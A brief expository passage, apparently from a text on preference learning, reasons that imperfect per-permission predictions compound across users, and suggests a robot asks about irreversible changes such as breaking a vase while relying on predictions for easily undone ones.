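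General knowledge is least helpful where people differ. Suppose a model predicts each of ten independent permissions correctly with probability 0.9. If its errors are also independent, it gets all ten right for only about 35% of users, and the robot can't identify those users from the predictions alone. Asking about all ten permissions would take as many questions as having no model. The robot can avoid most of those questions by relying on the predictions for changes that are easy to undo and asking only about changes that are not, such as breaking a vase.
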